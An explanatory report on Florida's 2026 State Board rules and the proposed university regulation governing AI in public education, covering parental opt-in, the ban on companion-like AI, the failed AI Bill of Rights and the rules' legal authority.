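# Florida's 2026 rules on artificial intelligence in public schools, colleges and universities

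## What Florida proposed in August 2026 and who decides

In 2026 Florida began writing statewide rules on artificial intelligence (AI) for public education, from prekindergarten to doctoral programs. Two state boards, each responsible for part of that system, took up three measures. The first would require school districts to add AI to their existing internet safety policies. The second would require the trustees of each state college to adopt policies on AI. The third would require every state university course syllabus to disclose how the instructor uses AI and to what extent students may use it.

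All three measures were still proposals in the last week of August, when Waagmeester (2026) reported on them together in *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD*. The universities' board was due to review the wording of its measure the following week. The board that covers both schools and colleges was scheduled to vote on September 16. Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *State board approves artificial intelligence guidelines for K-12 Schools, colleges* that it passed both of its rules that day. The universities' measure was not on that agenda.

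From here on, "the school rule" means the 2026 amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy, which dates from 2023. "The college rule" is Rule 6A-14.0719, which is new. "The university regulation" is a proposed amendment to Board of Governors Regulation 1.001.

### Three tiers, two boards

The State Board of Education has seven members and makes the rules for public schools through grade 12. It also supervises the 28 state colleges, open-access institutions that offer job certificates, two-year degrees and a limited range of bachelor's degrees. A separate body, the 17-member Board of Governors, oversees the 12 state universities.

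Florida's commissioner of education and its university chancellor, Mack and Rodrigues (2026), put enrollment at over 430,000 in the universities and over 700,000 in the colleges. The college figure is rounded up, since elsewhere in the same document they count 666,668 students enrolled in a course in 2024-25. Each college and university also has its own board of trustees.

On the school side, district school boards and the governing boards of charter schools are below the State Board, and the school rule applies to both. Each of Florida's 67 counties has one district school board. A charter school is a publicly funded school that its own board runs under a contract.

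Each of the three measures requires a local body to write a policy and sets out some of what the policy must contain, but none regulates students or teachers directly. The district or charter board therefore still decides whether a fourth-grade class uses a particular chatbot. The State Board has decided what that body must check beforehand and what it must tell parents, and has barred it from deploying a few kinds of AI.

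### How far this is the governor's policy

Waagmeester's headline attributes the whole effort to Governor Ron DeSantis's administration, which is roughly right, although DeSantis has no vote on any of it.

The governor appoints the members of the State Board, and the Florida Senate confirms them. The board alone appoints the commissioner of education, who heads the Florida Department of Education, the agency that drafts the board's rules. The board's general counsel explained this arrangement on July 22, 2026, just before the members chose a new commissioner, according to the Florida State Board of Education's *Minutes State Board of Education Meeting* (2026). Although the choice belonged to the board, Governor DeSantis had already recommended Henry Mack. Two members expressed thanks for the recommendation, and the vote was unanimous. The board also unanimously passed a package of rules on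 teacher preparation that day, after three members of the public had appeared in opposition.

Under the Florida Constitution, the governor appoints 14 of the 17 members of the universities' Board of Governors to seven-year terms, again with Senate confirmation. The other three seats go to the commissioner of education, the head of the statewide faculty council and the president of the state student association. Mack therefore sits on the universities' board while also running the department that writes rules for schools and colleges. DeSantis took office in January 2019, long enough ago for every appointed seat on both boards to have come up for appointment at least once.

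The governor is also clearly interested in the subject. WGCU's *New requirement given to Florida's schools* (2026) noted that restrictions on AI companies were among DeSantis's priorities for the year's legislative session. The bill containing them failed, but it would also have covered AI tools in schools, according to the Florida Senate's analysis. In late August, CBS News' *Florida moves to regulate AI in public colleges and K-12 schools* covered the education proposals alongside a state lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. DeSantis's view of the three education measures is less clear, and the administration did not answer Waagmeester's request for comment.

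These are the policies of DeSantis's appointees, though the governor's office has no formal role in the process. His influence is weakest at the district level, because voters elect the school boards that must write the schools' policies. His second term ends in January 2027, before the districts' deadline of July 1 that year. The appointed board members serve staggered terms, so they will not all leave with him.

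The main teachers' union, the Florida Education Association, did not oppose the school proposal. Its president, Andrew Spar, told Waagmeester that the union supports guidelines centered on protecting children, but with conditions, including that educators should not get more work without more support.

### From the June workshop to the September vote

The school rule came first. In early June the department said it wanted districts to extend their internet safety policies to AI, and it called a rule development workshop, a public meeting on a rule still being drafted. A draft was circulating by late July. The Capitolist's *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools* (2026) summarized it as letting parents opt a child in or out of AI tools in the classroom. The college rule became public about a month later, and WUFT's *Florida looks to require each state college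 to implement AI policies* (2026) reported it on August 26.

| Date (2026) | School rule | College rule |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Date set for the rule development workshop | |
| By July 29 | Draft in circulation | |
| August 24 | | Commissioner Mack approves the proposed rule |
| September 16 | State Board approves | State Board approves |
| Filing with the state | Date unconfirmed | Date unconfirmed |
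| Effective date | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The State Board met on September 16 at Polk State College in Winter Haven. The Florida State Board of Education's *September 16, 2026* agenda listed both AI rules as action items, which members take up one at a time, rather than consent items, which a board normally passes as a batch. The cover sheet for the school rule, the Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026), has a one-sentence summary saying that districts and charter schools will have to amend their internet safety policies to include AI. This understates the scope of the rule, which contains fifteen numbered requirements and three prohibitions. The cover sheet for the college rule, the Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of New Rule 6A-14.0719, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies* (2026), has a two-sentence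 summary covering definitions and the duty of trustees to adopt policies for students, staff and guests.

Both rules passed. WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026) also reported the vote on the requirements for districts and charter schools. The tally is unconfirmed, and so is whether members amended either text before voting. Readers can check the board's minutes, which normally record who moved each item, who spoke for or against it and how the vote went.

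The Florida Department of Education put two texts to the board, *6A-1.0957 Internet Safety Policy* and *6A-14.0719 Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions*. Both still have a blank history note at the foot, where Florida records the date of a new rule or amendment. The provisions described below come from these texts, so a district lawyer should compare them with the codified version in the Florida Administrative Code before relying on a particular clause.

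After the vote, Saunders (2026) reported in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* that parents will have to opt in before students in public and charter schools interact directly with AI instructional tools. This is the provision parents are most likely to notice, and the report matches the text proposed before the vote.

### The August 18 letter to Washington

State leaders presented the college rule to the federal government while it was still a proposal. On August 3, US Secretary of Education Linda McMahon wrote to the leaders of Florida's higher education system. Mack and State University System Chancellor Ray Rodrigues replied on August 18 in a 28-page letter that also carries the names of the college and university presidents. The questions they answered covered admissions, free speech, costs, foreign influence and how institutions would keep up rigor "in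 the age of AI," among other topics.

AI takes up less than a page of it. Mack and Rodrigues wrote that the technology promises "unimaginable benefits for humankind" and can also deprive a student of the chance to learn and to practice applying information. They told McMahon that both boards were in the process of adopting rules, and they picked out three provisions:

- State colleges must prohibit students from using AI on graded work unless the instructor explicitly permits it.
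- State colleges must notify the parents of enrolled minors who will be using an AI instructional tool directly.
- Universities would have to disclose, on every syllabus, faculty use of AI and the student use that the course permits.

The school rule does not appear in the letter at all, presumably because McMahon had asked about higher education.

The passage also makes the university side look more developed than it was. Mack and Rodrigues called Florida's approach comprehensive and ended by listing subjects that "institutions" must address: AI tools for teaching, AI tools for administration, and how the policies apply to each group on campus, including students, employees and visitors. That list matches the college rule almost item for item. But the language before the Board of Governors, as Waagmeester quoted it and as Mack and Rodrigues summarized it one paragraph earlier, concerns disclosure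 on syllabi. A reader in Washington could easily think that the universities faced the fuller set of duties.

### What each measure asks, and the terms it uses

| Measure | Who must act | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| School rule | District school boards and charter school governing boards | Amend the internet safety policy to cover AI instructional tools, with notice to parents, opt-in for direct use by students, review of tools, a public list of approved tools and protection of student data |
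| College rule | The trustees of each of the 28 state colleges | Adopt policies on AI that cover legal compliance, graded work, approved tools, AI literacy and notice to the parents of minors |
| University regulation (as proposed) | Each of the 12 state universities | Establish policies requiring every syllabus to disclose faculty use and permitted student use of AI |

Both State Board rules define artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is the kind that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video.

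An AI instructional tool is AI software that a school or college makes available to students for learning, including tutoring, practice, feedback and assigned work. The school rule's definition includes only software that uses generative AI, while the college rule's definition includes software that uses any kind of AI. A program that predicts which algebra exercise a student should try next, but generates nothing itself, could therefore fall under the college rule but not the school rule.

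The text put to the State Board would require a parent's agreement before a student uses any AI tool directly. This is an opt-in, so a student whose parent never returns the form could not use the tool. Under an opt-out, that student could use it unless the parent objected. The school would also have to tell parents about a comparable alternative without AI for children whose parents do not agree.

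Both rules also refer to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), a federal law that gives parents access to their children's education records and limits the disclosure of those records to others.

Dual enrollment, in which high school students take college courses, is where the school and college tiers overlap. Mack and Rodrigues reported that over 130,000 students earned credit this way through the state colleges in 2025-26, and cited that number as the reason for the college rule's clause on notifying parents. The clause is weaker than its counterpart for schools. A 16-year-old needs a parent's agreement to use an AI writing tutor offered by a high school, but if a state college offers the same tutor in a dual enrollment course, the college only has to notify the parents.

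## How a failed AI bill was followed by agency rules, and whether they bind

Before either board took up AI, DeSantis had asked the Legislature for a law on it. The Florida Senate passed a bill twice in the spring of 2026, but the House never voted on it. A few pages of the bill dealt with AI in classrooms, and months later the State Board approved rules that contained much of the same wording. The bill's failure matters legally as well as politically, because a Florida agency may make rules only where a statute gives it the power.

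### The AI Bill of Rights in the Legislature

DeSantis proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" in December 2025. MultiState's *Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" Tackles Chatbots and Privacy* noted that he was going against his own party, since President Trump and Republicans in Congress wanted to limit state regulation of AI. Republican Senator Tom Leek filed the proposal as SB 482 on December 22.

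Most of the bill concerned companies. Minors would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account with a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs through a continuing, human-like relationship. Bot operators would have had to remind users every hour that they were not talking to a person. Other sections would have restricted the sale of personal data, the commercial use of AI-made likenesses, and government contracts with AI firms tied to countries such as China and Russia. The state could have collected up to $50,000 for each violation of the chatbot and data sections.

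The Senate passed the bill 35-2 on March 4, after committee votes of 10-0 and 18-0, according to the official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026). The House received it the next day but had not acted on it when the session ended on March 13. A House version, HB 1395, died in a subcommittee. House leaders had assigned that version to four committees, usually a sign that they do not want a bill to pass, according to a news report quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a note on the legislation by the law firm Rumberger Kirk.

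DeSantis tried again in April, adding AI to the agenda of a special session on congressional districts. Senator Jason Brodeur filed the new bill, SB 2-D, and told colleagues it was "the same one we voted for last month" (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). The Senate passed it 37-1 on April 28, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, had already ruled it out. His procedural reason was that nobody had filed the legislation before the session started, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Session Won't Include AI, Vaccine Bills* (2026). DeSantis complained that no House member had filed a bill on the subject.

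Perez objected to the state regulating AI, though he did not dispute the aim of protecting children. He told reporters that AI was a national security concern and bigger than one state, and that he expected Congress to deal with it "soon," according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). In February he had also expressed "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech," as quoted in the Miami Herald's *DeSantis’ push for ‘AI Bill of Rights’ reaches Florida’s K-12 schools* (2026). Representative Sam Garrison, in line to become Speaker after the 2026 elections, agreed that the federal government should lead.

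Leek replied, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you." On the Senate floor he said there was "an inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain a relationship that a user believes is real. Representative Anna Eskamani, a Democrat from Orlando, shared his doubts about Congress. She expected no federal action, which she attributed partly to the influence of technology companies and the White House.

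Republican Erin Grall, the only senator who voted against the bill both times, thought it did too little. She called its parental opt-out for schools "permissive" and said lawmakers had lulled parents into believing the state was protecting their children.

Perez's argument fits the chatbot sections much better than the classroom section, because a state that tells its own public schools how to use software is running its schools, not regulating a national industry. Policy was not the only reason the bill failed. Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate — but House won’t touch it*, reported that relations between the two chambers were so bad that budget talks had barely moved, and that several other bills were also stuck.

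### What the bill would have done in classrooms

Published accounts disagree about whether the bill covered classrooms. Rumberger Kirk describes the bill as adding a section on AI instructional tools, 1006.1495, to the Florida Statutes. WGCU reported in June that the failed bill did not address how schools, colleges or universities could use AI.

The successive versions of the bill mostly support the law firm's account. The title of Leek's original, the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), lists no school provision. The Appropriations Committee, the bill's last committee stop, added one on February 18. The provision remained in the text the Senate passed on March 4, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), and SB 2-D kept it, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). The House version never had it, judging by the list of affected statutes in LegiScan's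 *FL H1395* (2026). WGCU's description is therefore accurate for the bill as Leek filed it and for the House version, but it is wrong about schools in the bill the Senate passed. It is right about colleges and universities, which section 1006.1495 did not cover.

| | Section 1006.1495 (failed bill) | School rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schools covered | Public schools, private schools and prekindergarten providers in the state program | District schools and charter schools |
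| Technology | Any AI, including machine learning | Generative AI only |
| Parents' control | Notice, with a right to opt out | Notice, with opt-in for direct use |
| Children who do not take part | Public schools must offer another activity, "without penalty" | Schools must offer a comparable tool without AI |
| Before grade 6 | No access unless staff direct and supervise it, or a student needs it for translation or a disability | Extra review of the tool |
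| Parents' view of the child's activity | Read-only access, or an answer to a written request within 30 days; no duty to keep transcripts | Tools must keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days |

The school rule is stricter than the bill on consent and record-keeping but looser for young children. Before grade 6, the bill would have allowed ordinary use in class under a teacher's direction but not unsupervised use, such as a third grader working alone at home with an AI tutor from the school. The school rule does not prohibit such unsupervised use if the tool passes the extra review and a parent agrees.

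The wording that the rules share with the bill is too close to be chance. The bill and the school rule both define an AI instructional tool as software that a school makes available for "instruction, tutoring, practice, feedback, or completing educator-directed assignments." The school rule also uses the term "educational entity," which the bill defined but Florida Department of Education drafters carried over without a definition. Both State Board rules include the bill's description of companion-style products, which simulate friendship or use relationship-building features to keep a student engaged. Leek told senators in February that companies specializing in educational AI had advised on the definitions, so vendors had some influence on the language that now governs them.

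The rules do not cover the rest of the AI Bill of Rights. The State Board cannot fine a chatbot company or regulate the sale of consumer data.

The House may never vote on the classroom provisions as an agency rule either. Florida sends a rule to the Legislature for ratification only if its projected costs are high enough, and News From The States reported in August that the school rule was not expected to need ratification.

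### Florida's test for an agency rule

The test is in section 120.52(8) of the Florida Statutes, part of the state's Administrative Procedure Act. A rule is an "invalid exercise of delegated legislative authority" if it has any one of six defects:

- The agency materially failed to follow the rulemaking procedure.
- The agency exceeded its grant of rulemaking authority.
- The rule enlarges, modifies or contravenes the law that it implements.
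- The rule is vague or gives the agency unbridled discretion.
- The rule is arbitrary or capricious.
- The rule imposes costs that a cheaper alternative would avoid while achieving much the same thing.

Most disputes over authority concern the unnumbered paragraph below that list, which lawyers call the "flush-left paragraph." An agency needs both a grant of rulemaking power and a specific law to carry out. It may not adopt a rule merely because the rule is reasonably related to a statute's purpose or because the subject is within the agency's general class of powers.

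In *Save the Manatee Club*, a leading case from 2000, a state appeals court held that the question is whether a statute contains a specific grant of authority for the rule, "not whether the grant of authority is specific enough." In practice, an agency needs permission to make rules on the subject, but not separate permission for every clause.

The same court applied this reasoning to the State Board in 2015. The United Faculty of Florida, a union of college and university faculty, had challenged a rule that raised the qualifying period for "continuing contracts," a form of tenure at state colleges, from three years to five and added performance criteria. In *United Faculty of Florida v. Florida State Board of Education*, a 2-1 majority upheld the rule in an opinion by Judge Wetherell (2015). The majority said that section 1001.02(1), the board's general power to make education rules, was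 not enough by itself. It found the authority in section 1001.02(6), which tells the board to set "minimum standards, definitions and guidelines" for state colleges on subjects that include personnel and contracting, and in two statutes on faculty employment. Judge Clark dissented, arguing that naming a subject for rulemaking in a statute does not let the board decide policy on it.

### The college rule's authority

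The college rule cites the same two subsections, 1001.02(1) and (6), as its authority, and adds several provisions of section 1001.64, on the powers of college trustees, as law it implements. Its purpose clause seems to draw on the statute's wording. The clause in the Florida Department of Education text refers to ensuring "quality of education for students" and "efficiency of operations," and section 1001.02(6) calls for standards that ensure the quality of education and efficient progress toward the colleges' mission.

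The board has a good legal basis for the AI rule, though not quite as good as in 2015, when it could also cite statutes that specifically mentioned faculty contracts and tenure. For AI, it relies on broad language about quality and the role of trustees. A challenge would still be hard to win, because whether students may use AI on graded work is plainly a question of educational quality, and the rule leaves most of the detail to the trustees.

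### Whether "internet safety" covers AI teaching tools

The school rule is more open to legal challenge. It cites section 1001.02(1) and (2)(n), on the board's own powers; section 1002.22, on student records; section 1006.1494, on students' online privacy; and section 1003.02(1)(g), the internet safety law. The Florida State Board of Education's cover sheet lists section 1002.33(3), from the charter school statute, instead of the rule's 1002.22(3), probably because of a typing error. The Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of New Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2023) shows that the 2023 version relied only on section 1001.02 and the internet safety law, so the department added the records and privacy statutes when it added AI.

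The internet safety law came from HB 379, which DeSantis signed in May 2023 and which also banned TikTok on school networks. It became the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2023-36* (2023). Each district must adopt a policy for "student access to the Internet provided by the school district," and the policy must do four things:

- limit students to age-appropriate material
- protect their safety when they use email, chat rooms and other direct electronic communications
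- prohibit hacking and other unlawful activity online
- block websites, web applications and software that do not protect students' personal information

The State Board's best argument is the next sentence, which is about as explicit as a grant of authority gets: the board "shall adopt rules to administer this paragraph." Most AI instructional tools are web applications that students reach through the district's connection, so a policy has to deal with what those tools show to children and what they do with personal data. A conversation with a chatbot is arguably a direct electronic communication too, although legislators in 2023 were probably thinking of conversations with other people. The records and privacy statutes support the clauses on student data. Wetherell's opinion also helps the board, because under it an agency can substantially change its rules without a new statute where the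 Legislature has clearly delegated the subject.

A challenger would first point out that much of the school rule has nothing to do with "student access to the Internet." Districts must review whether AI tools improve learning, make sure that the tools are viewpoint neutral and match state academic standards, address plagiarism, and train teachers. A tool could be safe online and still fail all of those requirements. The rule would also apply to a program that runs on a school laptop with no internet connection, and to homework that a student does over the family's own internet service. Charter schools are a separate problem, because the paragraph imposes its duties on district school boards and does not mention charter schools. The board would likely reply that all of this is reasonably related to keeping children safe online, but the flush-left paragraph rules out that kind of argument.

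The challenger could also argue that the Senate would have had no need to write section 1006.1495, in the failed bill, if the board already had this power. Another bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 1194* (2026), would have amended section 1001.03 to require the State Board to adopt statewide standards for AI. Its sponsor, too, apparently thought the board needed an instruction. Neither AI rule cites section 1001.03.

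That history is weak evidence, though. The House never voted on section 1006.1495, and Perez's objections were about the federal government, not the board. Legislators often spell out powers that an agency already has. The Senate's section would also have bound private schools and put duties directly on vendors, which an internet safety rule for public schools could not do.

An administrative law judge can strike down part of a rule and leave the rest, so the outcome of a challenge would probably differ from clause to clause. The core of the rule would likely survive. The clauses on personal data and student records have the firmest support, followed by the review for age-appropriateness. Parental opt-in has less support because none of the four aims mentions a parent's permission, though asking for it is a plausible way to administer limits on content and data. The clauses on academic integrity,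 effectiveness and teacher training have the least support and might not survive.

None of this applies directly to the university regulation, because the Board of Governors gets its power over the universities from the state constitution, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the board when it uses that power.

### The 2025 challenge to the syllabus rule

A dispute over course syllabi shows how a challenge to a rule works. On November 13, 2025, the State Board amended Rule 6A-14.092, which already required state colleges to post the syllabi of core general education courses online at least 45 days before classes began. The amendment extended this requirement to all courses and added descriptions of assignments. Kathy Hebda, the state's college chancellor, said that students should know what a course requires before they enroll. Robert Cassanello, president of the United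 Faculty of Florida, said that public posting would put "a target on the backs of our professors and students." WUSF reported both statements in *Faculty unions challenge Florida plan to post college syllabi and course assignments*.

The faculty union and its parent, the Florida Education Association, challenged the proposed rule at the Division of Administrative Hearings, a state body whose judges hear disputes over agency rules. A challenger must show that the rule substantially affects it, and an association can do so through its members. In the Florida Education Association's *Petition to Determine the Invalidity of Proposed Rule 6A-14.092* (2025), the unions argued that no statute authorized the department to regulate syllabi in such detail, and that the Legislature would have written this into the law if it had wanted it. They also called the rule vague and arbitrary.

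The petition itself quoted a passage about programs that certify teachers where it should have quoted the statute on textbook costs that the rule implements. That is a serious mistake in a case that depends on comparing a rule with its statute.

No judge ruled on the argument. The Florida Department of Education announced the outcome on February 9, 2026, under the headline *Unions Lose Another Frivolous Legal Challenge as Florida Advances Course Transparency*, but according to the announcement itself, the unions withdrew. A withdrawal sets no precedent, so the question of how much detail the board may add to a thin statute remains open.

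An earlier case more closely resembles the "internet safety" problem because it also involved the reach of a short statutory phrase, "school library media center." In 2023, Judge Darren Schwartz dismissed the Florida Education Association's challenge to two department rules on school books (WLRN, 2023).

The board has a good record in these cases, but none of them involved a rule on a subject that one chamber had just declined to legislate on. It is also unclear who would sue. The teachers' union gave the school rule conditional support in August. A vendor that a district refuses to approve or a charter school that objects to the paperwork might have a reason to sue. The agency has to prove that a proposed rule is valid, but the burden of proof shifts to the challenger once the rule is in force.

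It is unconfirmed whether anyone has challenged either AI rule since September. A rule in force binds the bodies it covers unless a judge strikes it down, so a school board that thinks the state has overreached must still write its AI policy.

### President Trump's order and federal law

Perez relied heavily on Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, but the order does less than Perez's remarks implied. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the secretary of commerce to review those laws. States with laws that the administration considers "onerous" could lose federal money for expanding high-speed internet. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a recommendation for a single national framework.

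An executive order directs federal agencies and does not cancel state laws. Only Congress, a court or a federal agency acting under a statute can override a state law. DeSantis made the same point during the session.

The order treats child safety separately, but how much is open to interpretation. According to Rumberger Kirk, the order leaves states room to regulate on child safety, so its effect on the bill's school provisions was "likely attenuated." The Senate's analysis places the protection more precisely, in the recommended national framework, which must ensure that children are protected. That requirement concerns future legislation and does not clearly stop the task force from suing over a state law on children and AI.

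The White House issued its framework on March 20, 2026, as recommendations to Congress. The framework did not change state law either, and five weeks later Perez and Garrison still spoke of federal legislation as something they expected.

The State Board's rules are a less likely federal target than the bill was, because they bind public schools and colleges and affect AI companies only as sellers to those institutions. Rumberger Kirk thought preemption problems could still arise where a law requires AI developers to disclose information. The school rule requires vendors to disclose known limitations of their tools, but only as part of a district's approval process, and a company that objects can decline to sell to the district.

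### What the next governor could change

The governor who takes office in January 2027 cannot repeal either State Board rule by signing an order. Repealing or amending a rule requires public notice, a chance for comment and a board vote, just as making one does. A new governor would influence the rules mainly by appointing board members, who serve four-year terms, and would need to fill four of the seven seats for a majority. That majority could also choose a different commissioner. Sitting members might go along with a new governor before then, as they did with DeSantis when he recommended Mack.

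The school rule could then change quickly. It went from workshop to vote in under three months, so a willing board could postpone the districts' July 1, 2027, deadline before it arrived. Under Wetherell's reasoning, a board would be as protected in loosening the rule as in tightening it. Change at the universities would take longer because members of the Board of Governors serve seven-year terms.

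The other way is through the Legislature, where a governor can propose and veto bills but needs both chambers to pass them. A statute could give the State Board express authority over AI, which would end most of the argument about internet safety, or it could bar the board from regulating it. Garrison's stated preference for federal action makes a new AI Bill of Rights doubtful in the House, whoever is governor.

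Section 1006.1495 of the failed bill would have let parents opt out. If the Legislature passed it unchanged, the State Board would have trouble defending its stricter opt-in rule, because a rule may not modify or contravene the law it implements. Parents could then have less control over direct use than they have under the rule.

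## Deciding which AI tools the school rule covers and which it forbids

A district writing its AI policy will probably start with a list of the software its students already use. It must then check each product against the rule's definition and a separate prohibition. The rule's duties, such as notifying parents and reviewing the tool, apply only to products that meet the definition. The prohibition bars all companion-like AI, including products the definition leaves out.

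### Four questions about a product

Most of the duties apply only to an "artificial intelligence instructional tool." The definition in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* comes down to four questions:

1. Does the product use generative AI?
2. Does the school make it available to students?
3. Is it for educational purposes, such as tutoring or feedback?
4. Does it interact with students?

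If any answer is no, the product is not an AI instructional tool.

Chatbots and image generators clearly use generative AI. Other software is harder to classify because the definition follows "generative artificial intelligence" with "including machine learning." Machine learning is a much broader set of techniques for finding patterns in data, used in spam filters and in software that predicts which students will drop out. The phrase looks like a leftover from the Florida Senate's wording, which covered any AI. The department's drafters added "generative" and kept the rest. Read literally, the phrase could extend the rule to every adaptive program. The better reading is that machine learning counts only when it generates content, because otherwise adding "generative" would have no effect.

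The second question excludes a chatbot that a child uses privately at home, even for homework, and a lesson planner that only teachers can open. The case is harder if a teacher tells a class to ask ChatGPT three questions that evening, using accounts the students opened themselves. The rule defines "instructional use" to include homework, but the school has not supplied the tool. A cautious district would treat any product it requires as one it makes available, because parents would otherwise not be told about software their child has to use. Districts should also watch for updates, because a school starts offering generative AI if the word processor on student accounts gains a writing assistant, even if nobody at the school chose to add it.

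Few classroom products will fail the third question, because the listed purposes are only examples. A chatbot that answers questions about bus times would fail it.

The fourth question comes from an exclusion at the end of the definition. It removes systems that do not interact with students, and also systems used for "analyzing, classifying, predicting, detecting, or optimizing decision making based on existing data." The two groups are joined by "or," so a product that fits either one is excluded. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only software whose final output is a score, a label or a forecast. Taken literally, it would also exclude a chatbot that comments on essays, since the chatbot analyzes existing writing, even though the definition lists feedback among its examples.

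The rule also treats "directly using" a tool as narrower than interacting with it. Parents get an opt-in choice only if the student will use the tool directly, which implies that students do not operate every AI instructional tool. The most likely example is a chatbot that a teacher runs on the classroom screen while children call out questions.

Software that monitors students' wellness can fall outside the school rule. Getting Smart's *What is the Role of School Counselors in the Age of AI?* (2025) names Securly among the platforms that do this monitoring and identify students at risk. A program that scans for warning signs and alerts staff, without conversing with anyone, is not an AI instructional tool, so the rule's limit on "undisclosed behavior monitoring" does not apply to it, although privacy law still does.

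### The ban on companion-like AI

District and charter boards may not adopt policies that deploy AI "designed, marketed, or configured" to do any of the following:

- meet a student's social or emotional needs, including social emotional learning, which means teaching skills such as managing feelings and getting along with others
- simulate friendship, companionship or an emotional relationship with a student
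- use relationship-building or humanlike features to encourage a student to keep interacting

The ban covers "any form of artificial intelligence," so the four questions do not limit it, and a product can violate it without generating or teaching anything. In August, CBS News described the ban more narrowly, as a limit on AI instructional tools.

Any one of "designed, marketed, or configured" is enough to make a tool forbidden. A school could turn a neutral chatbot into a forbidden one by instructing it to act as a student's confidant. A vendor's advertising could also disqualify a product, even if the software behaves like any other tutor.

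The July draft instead defined an AI instructional tool as learning software without the companion traits. A friendship chatbot would have fallen outside that definition rather than being banned, so a school offering one would have had no duty under the rule to notify parents, review the product or put it on the public list.

Even careful readers missed this. The Capitolist reported in July that the tools "will not be designed to simulate friendships." In an earlier note on JD Supra, Rumberger Kirk likewise took similar language in the Senate bill to state what AI systems "may not be."

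Waagmeester reported that by late August the department had rewritten the traits as a prohibition. It also widened the first item from "social needs" to "social or emotional needs, including Social Emotional Learning." The college rule still has the older structure, so its definition excludes companion chatbots and no clause forbids them.

Some of the new wording is awkward. Boards may not "adopt policies that deploy" these products, but a counselor could sign students up for a free app without any policy. The literal wording may not cover that, though a board that knew about it would have trouble defending it. The July 1, 2027, deadline applies only to the policy amendments. The ban has no date of its own, so it presumably binds boards as soon as the rule takes effect.

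The rule also has no exception for students with disabilities. A speech therapist might want an AI program that lets an autistic student rehearse conversations, which is a social need in any ordinary sense. A district should get legal advice before refusing such a program, because federal disability law may require it to provide the support in some form.

### Five products put through the test

| Product | Generative AI? | School supplies it to students? | For learning? | Interacts with students? | AI instructional tool? | Does the ban apply? |
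|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math tutor chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it has companion features |
| AI-writing detector | No | Usually staff only | No | No | No | No |
| Adaptive quiz without generated text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Only if it has companion features |
| General chatbot on school accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Counseling chatbot | Usually | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

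The writing detector is the easiest case. It falls outside the definition even if a school lets students check their own drafts with it, because "detecting" is one of the excluded purposes.

The math tutor is clearly an AI instructional tool, but its personality may make it a forbidden one. Suppose it appears as a cartoon fox that greets a child by name, remembers yesterday's fractions and suggests doing one more problem. The fox is a humanlike feature, and it encourages the child to continue. On a literal reading, the district cannot use the tutor. A narrower reading would allow practice that serves a lesson and forbid only features meant to hold a child's attention for its own sake. The words "for the purpose of" give that reading some support, because they suggest that the vendor's reason for building the feature matters.

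A district could check whether sessions end when the exercises do, and whether the vendor promotes the product by how much students learn or by how long they use it. It could also ask the vendor to switch the character off. For a firmer answer, it can petition the department for a declaratory statement, which is a Florida agency's formal opinion on how its rules apply to particular circumstances.

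The adaptive quiz picks the next question from a fixed bank, so it generates nothing and probably doesn't require the notices and reviews. But the ban covers all AI. If the same fox appears in the quiz and pleads with students to come back every evening, the district may be deploying a forbidden product, even though it never had to list the quiz.

A general chatbot on school accounts is an AI instructional tool once the school offers it for schoolwork. Students will also bring it their personal problems, but that alone does not break the ban, which depends on what the product is designed, marketed or configured to do. Vendors do not always separate schoolwork from personal support. Getting Smart lists SchoolAI, MagicSchool and ChatGPT among the chatbots used for student support, including on social and emotional issues. A district may have to approve some functions of a product and disable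 others.

The ban's first item covers a counseling chatbot meant to help a student with anxiety or loneliness, and it hardly matters whether the chatbot is also an instructional tool. A chatbot that explains graduation requirements or college applications is different because it serves no emotional need. Still, The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage* (2025) raised the concern that students who rely on such tools have fewer chances to form the real-life relationships that lead to jobs.

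The first item might even cover software that students never see. Edutopia described Lenny Learning, a program that writes lesson plans for staff, including one on empathy and support for a classmate returning to school. The phrase "meet a student's social or emotional needs" does not require the AI to talk to the student. A district could answer that the counselor meets the need and the software only drafts the lesson. That seems the more natural reading, but the explicit mention of social emotional learning makes it less safe to rely on.

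### How many teenagers use AI for support, and what it does to them

Surveys differ widely on how common this is. KJZZ (2026) cited a fall 2025 study in which about one in eight adolescents had asked AI chatbots for mental health advice, two-thirds of them at least monthly. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, puts the figure at three in ten for both young adults and teenagers. The young-adult figure comes from a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organization, but the teenage figure comes from a 2024 survey on mental health apps and online therapy, so that figure may include products without AI.

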